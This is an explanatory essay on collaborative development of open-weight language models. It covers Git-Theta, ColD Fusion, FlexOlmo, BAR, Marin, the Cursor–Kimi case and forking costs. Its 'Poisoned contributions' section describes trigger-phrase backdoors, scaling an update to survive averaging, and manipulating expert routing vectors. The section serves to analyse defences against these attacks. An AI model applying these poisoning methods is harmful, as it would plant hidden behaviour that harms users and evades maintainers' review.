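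W ← W − η (0.2 √max(r, c) · UVᵀ + λW),

where the last term pulls the weights gently towards zero. Moonshot reported that this reached the same results as AdamW, the usual optimizer, with about 52% of the computation.

At the scale of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, some of the scores that determine which words the model attends to also grew out of control. Moonshot added a step that shrinks the weights responsible whenever a score passes 100. It then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without the sudden jumps in error that often interrupt such runs, and released the weights in July 2025. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, used Muon to train GLM-4.5, which it released the same month.

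Nobody in the contest set out to improve Kimi, but Moonshot took a published idea, fixed it and published the fixes for other developers to use. Among large AI developers, this is probably the closest equivalent to Intel and AMD's shared work on Linux, although the AI developers share methods, which companies that publish nothing can also use.

### Data, tests and complaints

Model developers get small amounts of data back. Ai2's training material for the OLMo 2 chat models includes about 7,000 conversations from OpenAssistant, a project whose volunteers wrote and rated example answers in 2023.

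Outside testers also give developers results they might not welcome. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it cited a second-place ranking on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Complaints are far more common than contributions. In *When Models Meet Users* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues labelled the topics of 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Of 781 labels, 137 concerned access and licensing, often because Meta makes people request permission to download Llama. Another 121 concerned getting a model to run. Only 36 were for bugs and errors, and seven for support of a particular language. The study left out pull requests, so its sample leans towards people who want help. But *A Cartography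 of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) also notes that users mostly ask for documentation, support or wider access and seldom improve the model directly.

Requests can help a developer decide what to train on next. If seven people ask for a language, for example, that suggests adding it, but the developer still has to collect the data and do the training.

### An outsider's adapters in an official model

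None of these channels returns weights to the developer. There is one good candidate for a case in which a developer put an outsider's weights into its next official model, which was an image editor.

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 in late 2025 to replace version 2509, for which users had trained many LoRA adapters. Qwen says on the model card that the new version "integrates selected popular LoRAs directly into the base model", so people get their effects without loading the adapters separately. Its two examples are better control of lighting and the ability to show a scene from a new viewpoint. Alibaba Cloud repeats the claim in its own announcement.

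The card does not name the adapters' creators. *Qwen Image Edit ComfyUI*, a collection of files for running the model, includes lighting and viewpoint adapters for version 2509 by the user dx8152, but nothing confirms that Alibaba chose these.

The meaning of "integrates" is also unclear. Alibaba may have merged the adapters by adding each one's product BA to the base weights, in which case the official model contains outsiders' weight updates. It may instead have used the adapters to generate example pictures and trained the new model on those, so that outsiders contributed data. Or it may have borrowed only the idea, training the model to do the same things with data of its own.

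Even on the most generous reading, this differs from upstreaming a patch. Alibaba looked through other people's public adapters, took the popular ones and published no record of who made them. Without a submission procedure, a reviewer's response or named credit, the makers gained none of the standing that a kernel contributor builds up. For language models, there is no comparable public example from a major developer.

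### How much people work together on models

*The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) is the broadest measurement, but its data on 348,181 Hugging Face models, collected in October 2023, is now old. In that data, 87% of model repositories had a single contributor, and 89% of about 100,000 developers had never worked on the same model repository as anyone else. No repository had more than 18 people making changes, though one had a community of 246, including everyone who had started a discussion.

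These numbers make collaboration look rarer than it is. The repository with 18 contributors belongs to BLOOM, a language model built with help from more than 1,000 volunteers. Most of them worked on data, code and tests elsewhere, and only a few uploaded files to the repository. Osborne and colleagues point out that most open-source software projects are also the work of one person. But the largest software projects have far more contributors than any model repository. A single release of the Linux kernel has thousands, compared with 18 over the whole history of the busiest model repository.

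Research code is a better comparison because it comes from the same field but people can patch it. *Towards a Change Taxonomy for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Bhatia, Eghan and colleagues, 2022) used 2019 data on 1,346 machine-learning projects linked to academic papers.

| Step | Share |
|---|---|
| Forks in which somebody changed anything | 9% of 67,369 |
| Changed forks that sent changes back | 42% |
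| Changes sent back that the original project accepted | 52% |

Multiplying the last two figures suggests about one in five of the changed forks improved the original. The projects also merged pull requests about 24 times faster than GitHub projects in general. Bhatia and colleagues found that people mostly kept back changes that mattered only to them, such as their own data, settings and special features. But the original projects missed some generally useful work, including 11.4% of bug fixes.

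People in this field do send their work back when there is a way to do it. There are hundreds of thousands of derivative models, and if even one in a hundred had been incorporated into an official release, developers would regularly announce such contributions. The lack of a procedure for contributing explains the shortage of contributions more than unwillingness to share does.

### Cursor and Kimi

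Some improvements stay private because they are valuable. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 and presented it as its own work. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours a developer known as Fynn had intercepted the tool's network traffic and found the name of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the model's internal label. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger calling it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start.

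Cursor said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into Moonshot's Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued Kimi's pretraining on data that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a close imitation of its own product, with the same tools the finished model would have. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal test, up from 44.2 for the previous Composer.

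Moonshot got none of the new weights, but it congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), calling this "the open model ecosystem we love to support". Moonshot also said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Under the licence, companies can keep their changes private, and the only condition is that very large commercial products display the Kimi name. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor might not have met that condition at first.

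Moonshot could read Cursor's technical report, as could everyone else. Cursor shows, for instance, that a small Qwen model did better in later reinforcement learning the more its error on code fell during continued pretraining. The report also describes how Cursor rewards the model for summarising its own work when a task becomes too long for its memory. As with Muon, the method came back without the weights. Cursor also kept its training data and its test private.

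Moonshot then lost its best-known user. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* predicted that Cursor might soon no longer need Moonshot's weights. In June Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reported that Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, had pretrained a model of more than 1.5 trillion weights from scratch instead of building on Moonshot's Kimi. By July the two were about to launch their first joint model, according to Constantin's *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (2026). Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete.

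Many companies use permissively licensed software in the same way. The investor Tunguz notes that Cursor built its editor on VS Code, Microsoft's open-source editor. That licence also allows Cursor to keep its changes private, but Cursor has to refit them to each new version of VS Code, which gives it a reason to send some of them upstream. Cursor had no such reason with Composer, because it could train from one release of Kimi and later move to a different base.

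A copyleft licence would not necessarily have made Cursor share Composer's weights, because Cursor runs the model on servers and never distributes the weights. To require sharing, the licence would need something like the AGPL's condition on network use, adapted for weights, and a company in Cursor's position would probably choose a different base model to avoid it.

### "Free labor" for Meta

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". Llama's weights had leaked online that March, and hobbyists were already running and fine-tuning the model on cheap hardware. The engineer thought Meta was the clear winner because it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor" and could put the results straight into its products.

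llama.cpp began as a way to run Llama on a laptop, and the work on longer context also started with Llama. *AI Exchange Platforms* (2025) counts more than 10,000 variants of Llama 3 on Hugging Face and describes the countless hours people spent adapting open models or compressing them for ordinary computers. Meta could use any published method or program without paying for it, and software that made Llama cheaper to run reduced Meta's costs as well as everyone else's.

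Meta's competitors could use the same outside work. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI all adopted YaRN, and llama.cpp soon ran Qwen as readily as Llama. If this work had given Meta a lasting advantage, it should have been visible after two years, but VentureBeat describes the two Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 as "severely lacking", and says that Meta had still not released the largest one by March 2026. Llama 4 may have disappointed for reasons that outside help could not have fixed, so this is evidence against a decisive advantage, but Meta may still have benefited. People who make derivatives have also moved on from Meta's models, and Qwen now has more than three times as many derivatives.

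The engineer was right about methods and code but wrong about the thousands of fine-tunes, which were the most visible part of the work. To use them, Meta would have had to merge them into its own model, with the losses that merging outsiders' work brings, and then carry the result over to the next generation. Llama 4 is a mixture-of-experts model and Llama 3 is not, so nobody could simply add a Llama 3 fine-tune to Llama 4, and Meta had to retrain those abilities itself.

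## Systems that accept outside contributions to the weights

Most developers of open-weight models have no procedure for accepting outside changes to the weights, but a few research groups have tried to design one. *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* (Raffel, 2021) set out what such a procedure would need, and several later attempts build on it.

### Raffel's five requirements

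Raffel's complaint was that developers spend a fortune training a model, release it and never update it. If the programming language Python had stayed as it was at its first release, it would have no Unicode text or Boolean variables, and it would lack thousands of bug fixes, most of them from its community of users. To develop a model as people develop Python, Raffel argued, they would need five things:

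- Small updates, so that a contributor can send a change without sending the whole model. Raffel and colleagues had already trained models to nearly full performance while changing as few as 0.5% of their weights.
- A way to merge changes that people make at the same time.
- A way to vet each change before accepting it, like the automatic tests that software projects run on a patch.
- Version numbers that tell users what to expect. A patch release would change some weights without making the model noticeably worse at any supported task, while a major release could replace all of them.
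- Modularity, so that somebody can add a part, such as one for a new language, and leave the rest alone.

Raffel illustrated this with an imaginary model called CLAMP. A university with little computing power trains a modest first version. A second university trains it further, changing only a few of the weights, and sends those back. Meanwhile, a foundation has also been training it, so the maintainers merge both updates and publish version 1.0.1.

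### Git-Theta

Raffel then helped build a Git extension for storing and merging such changes. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) compares it with Git LFS, the usual extension for large files. Git LFS treats a model as a single block of data, so changing one weight means storing another full copy. When two people have changed the same model, Git LFS reports a conflict and leaves them to resolve it.

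Git-Theta divides the model into parameter groups, such as weight matrices. When someone saves a new version, the program compares each group with the previous version. It keeps a reference to every group that has not changed and stores the others as compactly as it can. For a LoRA change to a matrix, for example, it stores the two thin matrices instead of the full new one. To restore a version, it works back through the history and adds up the changes. Different computers can round the same calculation slightly differently, so the program ignores differences too small to matter.

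If two branches have changed the same group, Git-Theta shows the user a menu with options to keep either change, discard both, or average them.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the tool on T0 3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, by saving six successive versions.

| Version saved | Git LFS | Git-Theta |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4 GB | 9.6 GB |
| LoRA training on one task | 11.4 GB | 0.27 GB |
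| Full fine-tune on a second task | 11.4 GB | 10.6 GB |
| Full fine-tune on a third task | 11.4 GB | 10.4 GB |
| Average of the two full fine-tunes | 11.4 GB | 10.6 GB |
| Unused vocabulary removed | 11.4 GB | Almost nothing |

Git-Theta needed 41.5 GB in total. The paper gives Git LFS's total as 57.0 GB, but the six entries add up to 68.4 GB, so the saving was either 27% or 39%. Most of the saving came from the two small changes. Full fine-tunes altered every group, so the only saving there came from ordinary compression. Git-Theta was also slower, taking almost eight minutes to save the LoRA version, while Git LFS took less than two and a half.

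Of the features on Raffel's list, Git-Theta provides small updates, a complete history and a basic form of merging, but it does nothing to vet contributions. A user can see which matrices a contributor changed, but not how the model's behavior will change. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, confirming that even a tiny numerical difference is harmless could require testing the model on every kind of input.

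No prominent open-weight model appears to be developed with Git-Theta. Hugging Face has since dealt with the storage problem by splitting files into chunks and storing each distinct chunk once, but this does not help people merge their work.

### ColD Fusion

Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues (2022), in *ColD Fusion*, turned merging into a repeating cycle:

1. A central repository publishes a base model.
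2. Each contributor downloads it and fine-tunes it on their own data.
3. The contributors upload their new weights and keep the data to themselves.
4. The repository averages the uploads and publishes the result as the next base model.

The researchers started from RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text. In each of 30 rounds they simulated eight contributors, each with a different dataset from a pool of 35. They fine-tuned the final model on every dataset and compared it with the original RoBERTa fine-tuned in the same way. The repeated rounds raised the average score by up to 2.33 points, compared with 0.92 for merging a set of fine-tunes only once and 1.62 for training one model on all the datasets together.

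Repetition probably helps because contributors return to a shared starting point before their models drift far apart, and because later rounds can correct errors from earlier ones. The model also became a better starting point for tasks that no contributor had trained on. With only 100 training examples for each new task, the gain reached 6.73 points.

The researchers simulated all of these contributors, so every contributor was honest, and the repository accepted whatever it received. Don-Yehiya and colleagues say they are offering a method, not a platform, and that a real service would need some way to keep out malicious or faulty models. As with Git-Theta, no major developer is known to manage its model this way. ColD Fusion meets only one of Raffel's requirements, merging, because contributors upload whole models and nobody vets them.

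### FlexOlmo

Averaging blends all contributions into the same weights. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by Ai2 and its university partners to keep them separate. The intended contributors are organisations such as hospitals and financial firms, which have useful data that they cannot legally share.

FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek's V3, but each expert comes from a different data owner. The experts are copies of each layer's feed-forward network, which processes every token separately after the attention part. Building the model takes four steps:

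1. The steward trains an ordinary model on public text. In the experiments this model had 7 billion weights and saw a trillion tokens.
2. A data owner downloads it and adds a second copy of the feed-forward network to every layer.
3. The owner freezes everything else and trains the new copy on private data, here 50 billion tokens.
4. The owner sends back the trained copy, and the steward places it beside the others.

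Each owner trains an expert alongside the same frozen public network, so experts trained independently can still work together. In a test with four experts, removing this step cut the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

The model also has to choose which experts to use for each token. Every expert therefore comes with a list of numbers, rᵢ, that describes its subject. The owner starts with the average of numerical summaries of its own documents and then adjusts it during training. If x is the model's internal representation of the current token, expert i gets the score

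sᵢ = rᵢ · x,

with a small deduction for every expert except the public one. The model runs the four experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. Adding an expert means adding one network per layer and its list of numbers, and removing an expert means deleting them. Nobody has to retrain the rest.

The full version had eight experts: the public one and seven for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The strongest competing method, Branch-Train-Merge (BTM), runs separate models and combines their predictions.

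| | General knowledge | Maths | Code | News writing | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 42.4 |
| Maths expert alone | 50.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| BTM | 59.4 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 52.4 |

FlexOlmo kept most of the maths expert's skill without its weakness on other tasks. Shi and colleagues report a 41% improvement over the public model, but the averages in their results differ by only 24%. About half of that gain comes from maths and code, where the public model performed very poorly because the researchers had reserved the best material for the experts.

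Keeping the data separate did little harm to performance. In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

An owner can also withdraw their data, which means deleting the expert trained on it. Since no other part of the model was trained on that data, deleting the expert removes the data's influence completely, which nobody can promise for an ordinary merge. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at news writing, but unrelated abilities barely changed.

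Sending weights instead of data does not guarantee that the data stays secret. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the maths data and tried to make it reproduce the rest. They succeeded with 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model that had not been trained on them. They advise owners of sensitive data to use a training method with formal privacy guarantees.

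A contribution is affordable for an organisation, though not for most hobbyists. Training the public model on a trillion tokens took 512 processors three days, or about 37,000 processor-hours. At that rate, training on 50 billion tokens would take about 1,800 processor-hours, and perhaps 50% more because the model in training is larger. At an illustrative $2 per processor-hour, this would cost around $4,000 to $6,000.

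The experiment did not include any real outside owners. The researchers assembled the "closed" datasets themselves, mostly from public sources, and trained every expert.

### Adding skills as well as knowledge

FlexOlmo's method works for pretraining, when a model mainly acquires knowledge. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that it fails for post-training. An expert trained to use software tools scored 20.3 when they froze all the shared parts and 46.4 when they let training adjust the parts that read and write tokens. A model needs new special tokens to call a tool, and the frozen parts could not learn them.

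Their successor method, BAR, unfreezes the shared parts in stages as each expert trains. It then averages the different versions of those parts and briefly trains a router on a sample of every expert's examples. The table shows the results as the researchers added four experts to a model with 7 billion weights.

| | Chat | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
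| Original model | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 31.3 |
| Plus maths expert | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 | 38.9 |
| Plus code expert | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 | 42.3 |
| Plus tool-use expert | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 46.5 |
| Plus safety expert | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 49.1 |

Retraining the model on everything together scored 50.5 when the researchers repeated the later part of pretraining, and 47.8 when they repeated only post-training. Averaging the weights of separately trained specialists produced a model that barely worked, scoring 6.5, because the specialists' weights had diverged too much. BAR therefore performs nearly as well as full retraining and is much easier to update. When the researchers replaced an older code expert with a better one, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category's score changed by more than two points.

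The paper's claim of no degradation to existing domains is roughly true of the skills the experts added, but the original model's chat score fell by ten points, though nobody had set out to change it. The safety score rose by more than twenty points before the safety expert was added, apparently because the general examples that the researchers mixed into every expert's training also trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

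BAR gives up some of FlexOlmo's independence. Contributors must share a sample of their training examples so that someone can train the router. Deleting an expert no longer removes all trace of its data unless the steward also recomputes the averaged parts without it. When the steward replaces the original model with a better one, every expert must be retrained.

### Marin, where the contribution is text

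Marin, a project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, accepts outside contributions at an earlier point. It trains models from scratch in public and invites anyone to try out a new architecture, training algorithm, dataset or evaluation. Contributors supply code, data or a recipe, and the project itself runs the training that produces the weights.

To propose an experiment to Marin, a contributor opens an issue on GitHub. Under Marin's guidelines, the experiment should test a hypothesis, and the issue should include the background, the problem and the result that would settle it. One experiment tried to reproduce Ai2's post-training of OLMo 2, and another looked for the best learning-rate schedule. Contributors submit code through pull requests. Under Marin's instructions, they should explain what they changed and why, and make sure the automatic checks pass before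 asking for a review.

Marin's public record includes failures. Its model with 32 billion weights became unstable partway through training, and its retrospective describes how the team diagnosed and fixed the problem while the run continued. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that only one person was looking after the run on most days.

The project has since grown. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) describes a training run that began in August 2026 for a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses eleven of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, which have 72 processors each, for about three months. That is 1.7 million processor-hours, or about $5 million at an illustrative $3 an hour. A foundation set up by Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive,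 donated the computing time. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives 1 December as the planned end of pretraining and links to a public prediction of the model's score.

Marin released Snowball, a model with 67 billion weights, in October 2026. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the leading open-weight models of similar size. Feuer attributes the gap partly to a shortage of good public data for reinforcement learning, which other new laboratories get around by buying private datasets.

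Here is how the four approaches compare on Raffel's requirements:

| | Git-Theta | ColD Fusion | FlexOlmo and BAR | Marin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small updates | Yes, if the change is small | No, whole models | One expert | Yes, as text |
| Merging | User picks one side or averages | Average of all uploads | Router chooses among experts | Ordinary Git for code; one training run for the model |
| Vetting | None | None | Tests, but no defence against bad contributors | Readable changes, automatic checks, small trial runs |
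| Versioning | Full history | A new base every round | Experts replaceable; a new base needs new experts | Full history of code and experiments |
| Modularity | No | No | Yes | In the code, not the weights |

### Testing one change against every ability

Vetting is the hardest of the five. A software test has a right answer, so a program can check it. Raffel's later article, *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (2023), quotes the software researcher Christian Kästner's point that a model is judged on whether it is "acceptable" rather than "correct". In 2021 Raffel worried mostly about the computation vetting would require, because people then had to fine-tune a model separately for each task to test it. Today's models can attempt most tasks directly, so a single test takes less computation, but a change might damage far more abilities.

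Suppose a maintainer tests each proposed change on 500 measures, about as many as Cohere used for its merges, and flags any drop large enough to occur by chance only one time in twenty. A harmless change will produce about 25 false alarms. The maintainer can demand stronger evidence before rejecting a change, but will then miss small amounts of real damage.

Small drops are expensive to detect. If the old and new models differ on 5% of questions (one gets the answer right and the other gets it wrong), the standard error of the difference in their scores is

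√(0.05 / N),

where N is the number of questions. For a drop of one percentage point to stand out at two standard errors, N has to be about 2,000, and that is for a single ability. Damage below the threshold can also add up. Twenty accepted changes that each cost the model 0.3 points in Turkish would cost it six points together, though no single test would have raised an alarm.

A maintainer also has to think of the right tests. The researchers could see BAR's loss of chat ability because they had included two chat tests. If they had tested only maths, code, tool use and safety, every added expert would have looked almost entirely beneficial.

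### Poisoned contributions

Those tests rely on the contributor being honest. A dishonest contributor can train a model to behave normally except when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and a maintainer who does not know the phrase has no reason to test for it. The harmful part would be in material that no reviewer can read, as with the xz backdoor.

Averaging offers less protection than it seems to. In ColD Fusion with eight contributors, each person's change enters the base model at an eighth of its strength. An attacker who wants to add a change δ can submit 8δ instead. If θᵢ is the base model in round i, the next one is then

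θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + (8δ + the other seven changes) / 8,

which contains δ in full. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest measuring the size of each update and evaluating the model regularly. A size limit would stop this attack in one round, but a patient attacker could stay under the limit and add a little in each of many rounds.

Separate modules are easier to clean up, because a steward who finds a bad FlexOlmo expert can delete it. But the contributor also supplies rᵢ, the vector that determines when the model uses the expert. Doubling rᵢ doubles the expert's score, so an attacker could get the expert used on subjects outside its expertise. A steward could prevent this by fixing the length of every rᵢ, but a contributor could still choose its direction to target a particular subject. Shi and colleagues tested whether users could extract a data owner's documents, but not whether a data owner could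 harm users, which anyone running such a system for strangers would need to know.

### Short-lived base models and who decides

Raffel's imaginary CLAMP improves through a long series of small updates, which assumes that people keep using the same model. Developers of open weights usually publish a new generation instead. In Raffel's terms, almost every release is a major one, and contributions to the old weights don't benefit the new ones unless somebody can transfer them. A FlexOlmo contributor who spends $5,000 on an expert would have to spend it again for the next base model, while a kernel developer whose driver is in the official tree has much less to redo.

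Somebody also has to decide which contributions to accept, and this takes more than technical judgement. In BAR, the code expert raised the code score by 28 points but lowered the chat score by five, a trade that a programmer would accept but someone who uses the model for conversation would not. ColD Fusion avoids the decision by accepting all contributions equally. FlexOlmo leaves part of the decision to users, who can switch off experts they do not want, though the steward still chooses which experts to offer.

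At Marin anyone can propose an experiment, but the core team decides what goes into a large run. The non-profit Open Athena employs all of Marin's full-time engineers, of whom there were ten in the summer of 2026. Hall credits Larry Dial with leading the choice of architecture and the final specification of the 535-billion-weight run, and Will Held with finding most of the data and running the experiments that determined its mixture. Linux also has a small number of maintainers who decide what to merge, but Marin has the resources for only one large run at a time. A proposal that misses one run may wait a year for the next, and whoever donates the computing time influences whether the next run happens.

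### Contributing data and recipes instead

Marin addresses most of these problems by avoiding contributions to weights. A new way to filter web pages, for example, is a few hundred lines of code, which a reviewer can read. The same code works for the next model, whatever its shape. If the code turns out to be harmful, the project can leave it out of the next run.

A recipe can also be tested on smaller models before anyone commits to a full run. According to Huxiu, Marin trained four models with between 1.6 and 27.7 billion weights before starting its largest run, using about 1% of the full run's computation. The trials revealed abnormal gradients, and the team changed the training formula to keep the large model stable. A change to finished weights cannot be tested this way, because it fits only the model it was made for.

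The history of AI also gives good reason for this kind of sharing. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) follows the statistician David Donoho in crediting much of the progress in AI to researchers who shared datasets, code and benchmarks and competed openly on them. YaRN and Muon are good examples of this pattern, which Recht traces back to work on recognising handwritten digits at Bell Labs in the 1960s.

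How much outsiders can contribute this way depends on what the developer publishes. Nvidia, for example, releases "a good amount, but not all" of the data behind its Nemotron models (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Outsiders can correct or extend the published data, but they cannot rerun the complete training recipe to see whether their changes helped.

Data can be poisoned as well. A reviewer can read a few thousand example answers but not the 18 trillion tokens in Marin's latest run. Contributors are therefore likely to have the most effect in post-training, where datasets are small enough to check, a trial costs far less than pretraining, and, according to Feuer, good public material is scarce.

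## What it takes to fork a model developer

People who contribute data or recipes still depend on the developer to use their work. If the developer ignores it, tightens its licence or stops publishing weights, their remaining option is to fork. When LibreOffice's founders left Oracle, they had a complete office suite to build on, and they released their own stable version four months later. A fork needs a suitable licence, complete materials, skilled people, money and a name, and published weights provide only some of these.

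Keeping a model running, altering it and training the next version are separate jobs with enormously different costs, whereas in software the same people can do all three with the same code. The table assumes $2 per processor-hour, the rate DeepSeek uses in its cost estimates.

| Aim | Example | Processor-hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy running | Eight-processor server for Muse Spark Open | 5,840 a month | $12,000 a month |
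| Change its behaviour | One small adapter | 4 | $8 |
| Change its behaviour | DeepSeek's training of R1 from V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Train it much further | Cursor's Composer 2 (rough estimate) | 7.2 million | $14 million |
| Build a successor | DeepSeek V3 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Build a successor | Llama 3.1 405B | 31 million | $62 million |

The training figures cover only the cost of computation, not salaries or data. DeepSeek's $5.6 million also leaves out its earlier research and failed trials.

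### Keeping a copy

Storing a large model is cheap, but running it takes powerful hardware. Muse Spark Open's 816 billion weights take up 1.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Meta says that two Apple Mac Studio desktops, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the entire model, so it must mean a copy with less precise weights. The model uses 42 billion weights for each token, and each machine reads 1.2 terabytes a second. At one byte per weight, two machines taking turns could produce at most about 29 tokens a second, which is fine for one person but far too slow for a public service. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* calls it impractical to run locally.

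Smaller models are very hard to withdraw. Runway, a video software company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, and hobbyists trained thousands of adapters for it. In August 2024 Runway deleted its repositories from Hugging Face without a public explanation, and programs that fetched the model from there stopped working.

The licence allowed redistribution, so users who had copies uploaded them again, and one of these mirrors became the usual source. For each large file, Hugging Face publishes a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, so people could confirm that a mirror held exactly the same weights. Existing adapters worked as before once users changed the address in their programs. Runway did not put the files back. Users could still get the 2022 model from the mirrors, but not an improved one.

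### Changing what a model will say

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. R1 refused to answer or repeated the official line on subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A month later Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, published an altered version called R1 1776, after the year of American independence.

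Perplexity had experts list about 300 censored subjects, then built a classifier to find questions about them, which produced 40,000 prompts in several languages. It collected factual answers, with the reasoning behind them, and trained R1 on these. It then tested the model on more than 1,000 questions and had people and other models judge whether the answers were evasive. Perplexity reported that the evasions had almost disappeared and that the model was as good at mathematics and reasoning as before.

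Perplexity needed neither DeepSeek's permission nor its data to do this. Users of a closed model can complain about a refusal, but only the developer can train the model to stop refusing.

DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, and a developer known as xlr8harder found it more restrictive about criticism of the Chinese government than the original. Perplexity would have had to repeat its work on the new version. Instead, it withdrew R1 1776 from its paid service for developers that August, although the weights stayed public. Can Rager and colleagues also found that a quantized copy of a smaller R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, gave some of the old refusals again.

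### Training a model much further

Perplexity changed R1's answers on a narrow range of subjects, but anyone who wants to teach a model a large body of new knowledge soon needs materials that the developer did not release.

Near the end of a training run, developers shrink the learning rate almost to zero so that the weights settle. Anyone who resumes training from the published weights has to raise it again, which makes the model worse at first. They also start without the running averages that the optimizer had built up. Training on new text then makes the model lose some of what it learned from the original data. The developer can reduce this effect by mixing in some of that data, but an outsider has to guess at a substitute. Some developers publish only the post-trained model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so outsiders have to start from a model already trained to behave in a certain way.

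Code is a smaller obstacle than data. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open and training it with reinforcement learning. Outsiders can use these tools to run the later stages of training if they have good enough examples and tasks.

Cursor overcame these obstacles by using a lot of computation. Moonshot's base supplied about a quarter of Composer 2's computation, so Cursor added roughly three times what Moonshot had used. The estimate in the table is based on Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, the base Cursor built on. K2 uses 32 billion weights per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which would take about 2.4 million processor-hours at the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3. Cursor's share would then be about 7.2 million processor-hours. The true figure is probably higher, because Moonshot trained K2.5 further than K2.

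Cursor could have paid for V3's final training run more than twice with the same money. Starting from another developer's weights is cheap when the change is small, but may save little for a company that wants a very different model. Unsurprisingly, Cursor and SpaceXAI pretrained their next model themselves.

### When European law treats a modifier as a developer

Anyone who trains a model this heavily may also take on legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider.

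The legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that the Commission adds an indicative rule of thumb:

C_modification > ⅓ · C_original,

where C is the computation used in training. A common estimate of C is six operations per weight in use per token. For V3, with 37 billion weights in use and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives

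C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Someone modifying V3 would therefore reach the threshold at about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost nearly $2 million in computing at DeepSeek's rates. A change like Perplexity's almost certainly takes far less computing. Composer 2 took about nine times the threshold for its base model, so Cursor would generally count as its provider if it offers the model in the EU.

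The rule is a crude guide to how much a model has changed. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a far stronger reasoner, with about 5% of the processor-hours used to train V3. An outsider who did the same would fall well under the rule's one-third threshold, but might still meet the legal test because the model's capabilities had changed so much.

Modifiers who can neither find out nor reasonably estimate how much computation trained the original model use fixed thresholds instead. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives these as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. Reaching the lower threshold costs only about $54,000 at V3's rate. A developer that conceals how much computation it used can therefore make a modifier's duties begin much sooner.

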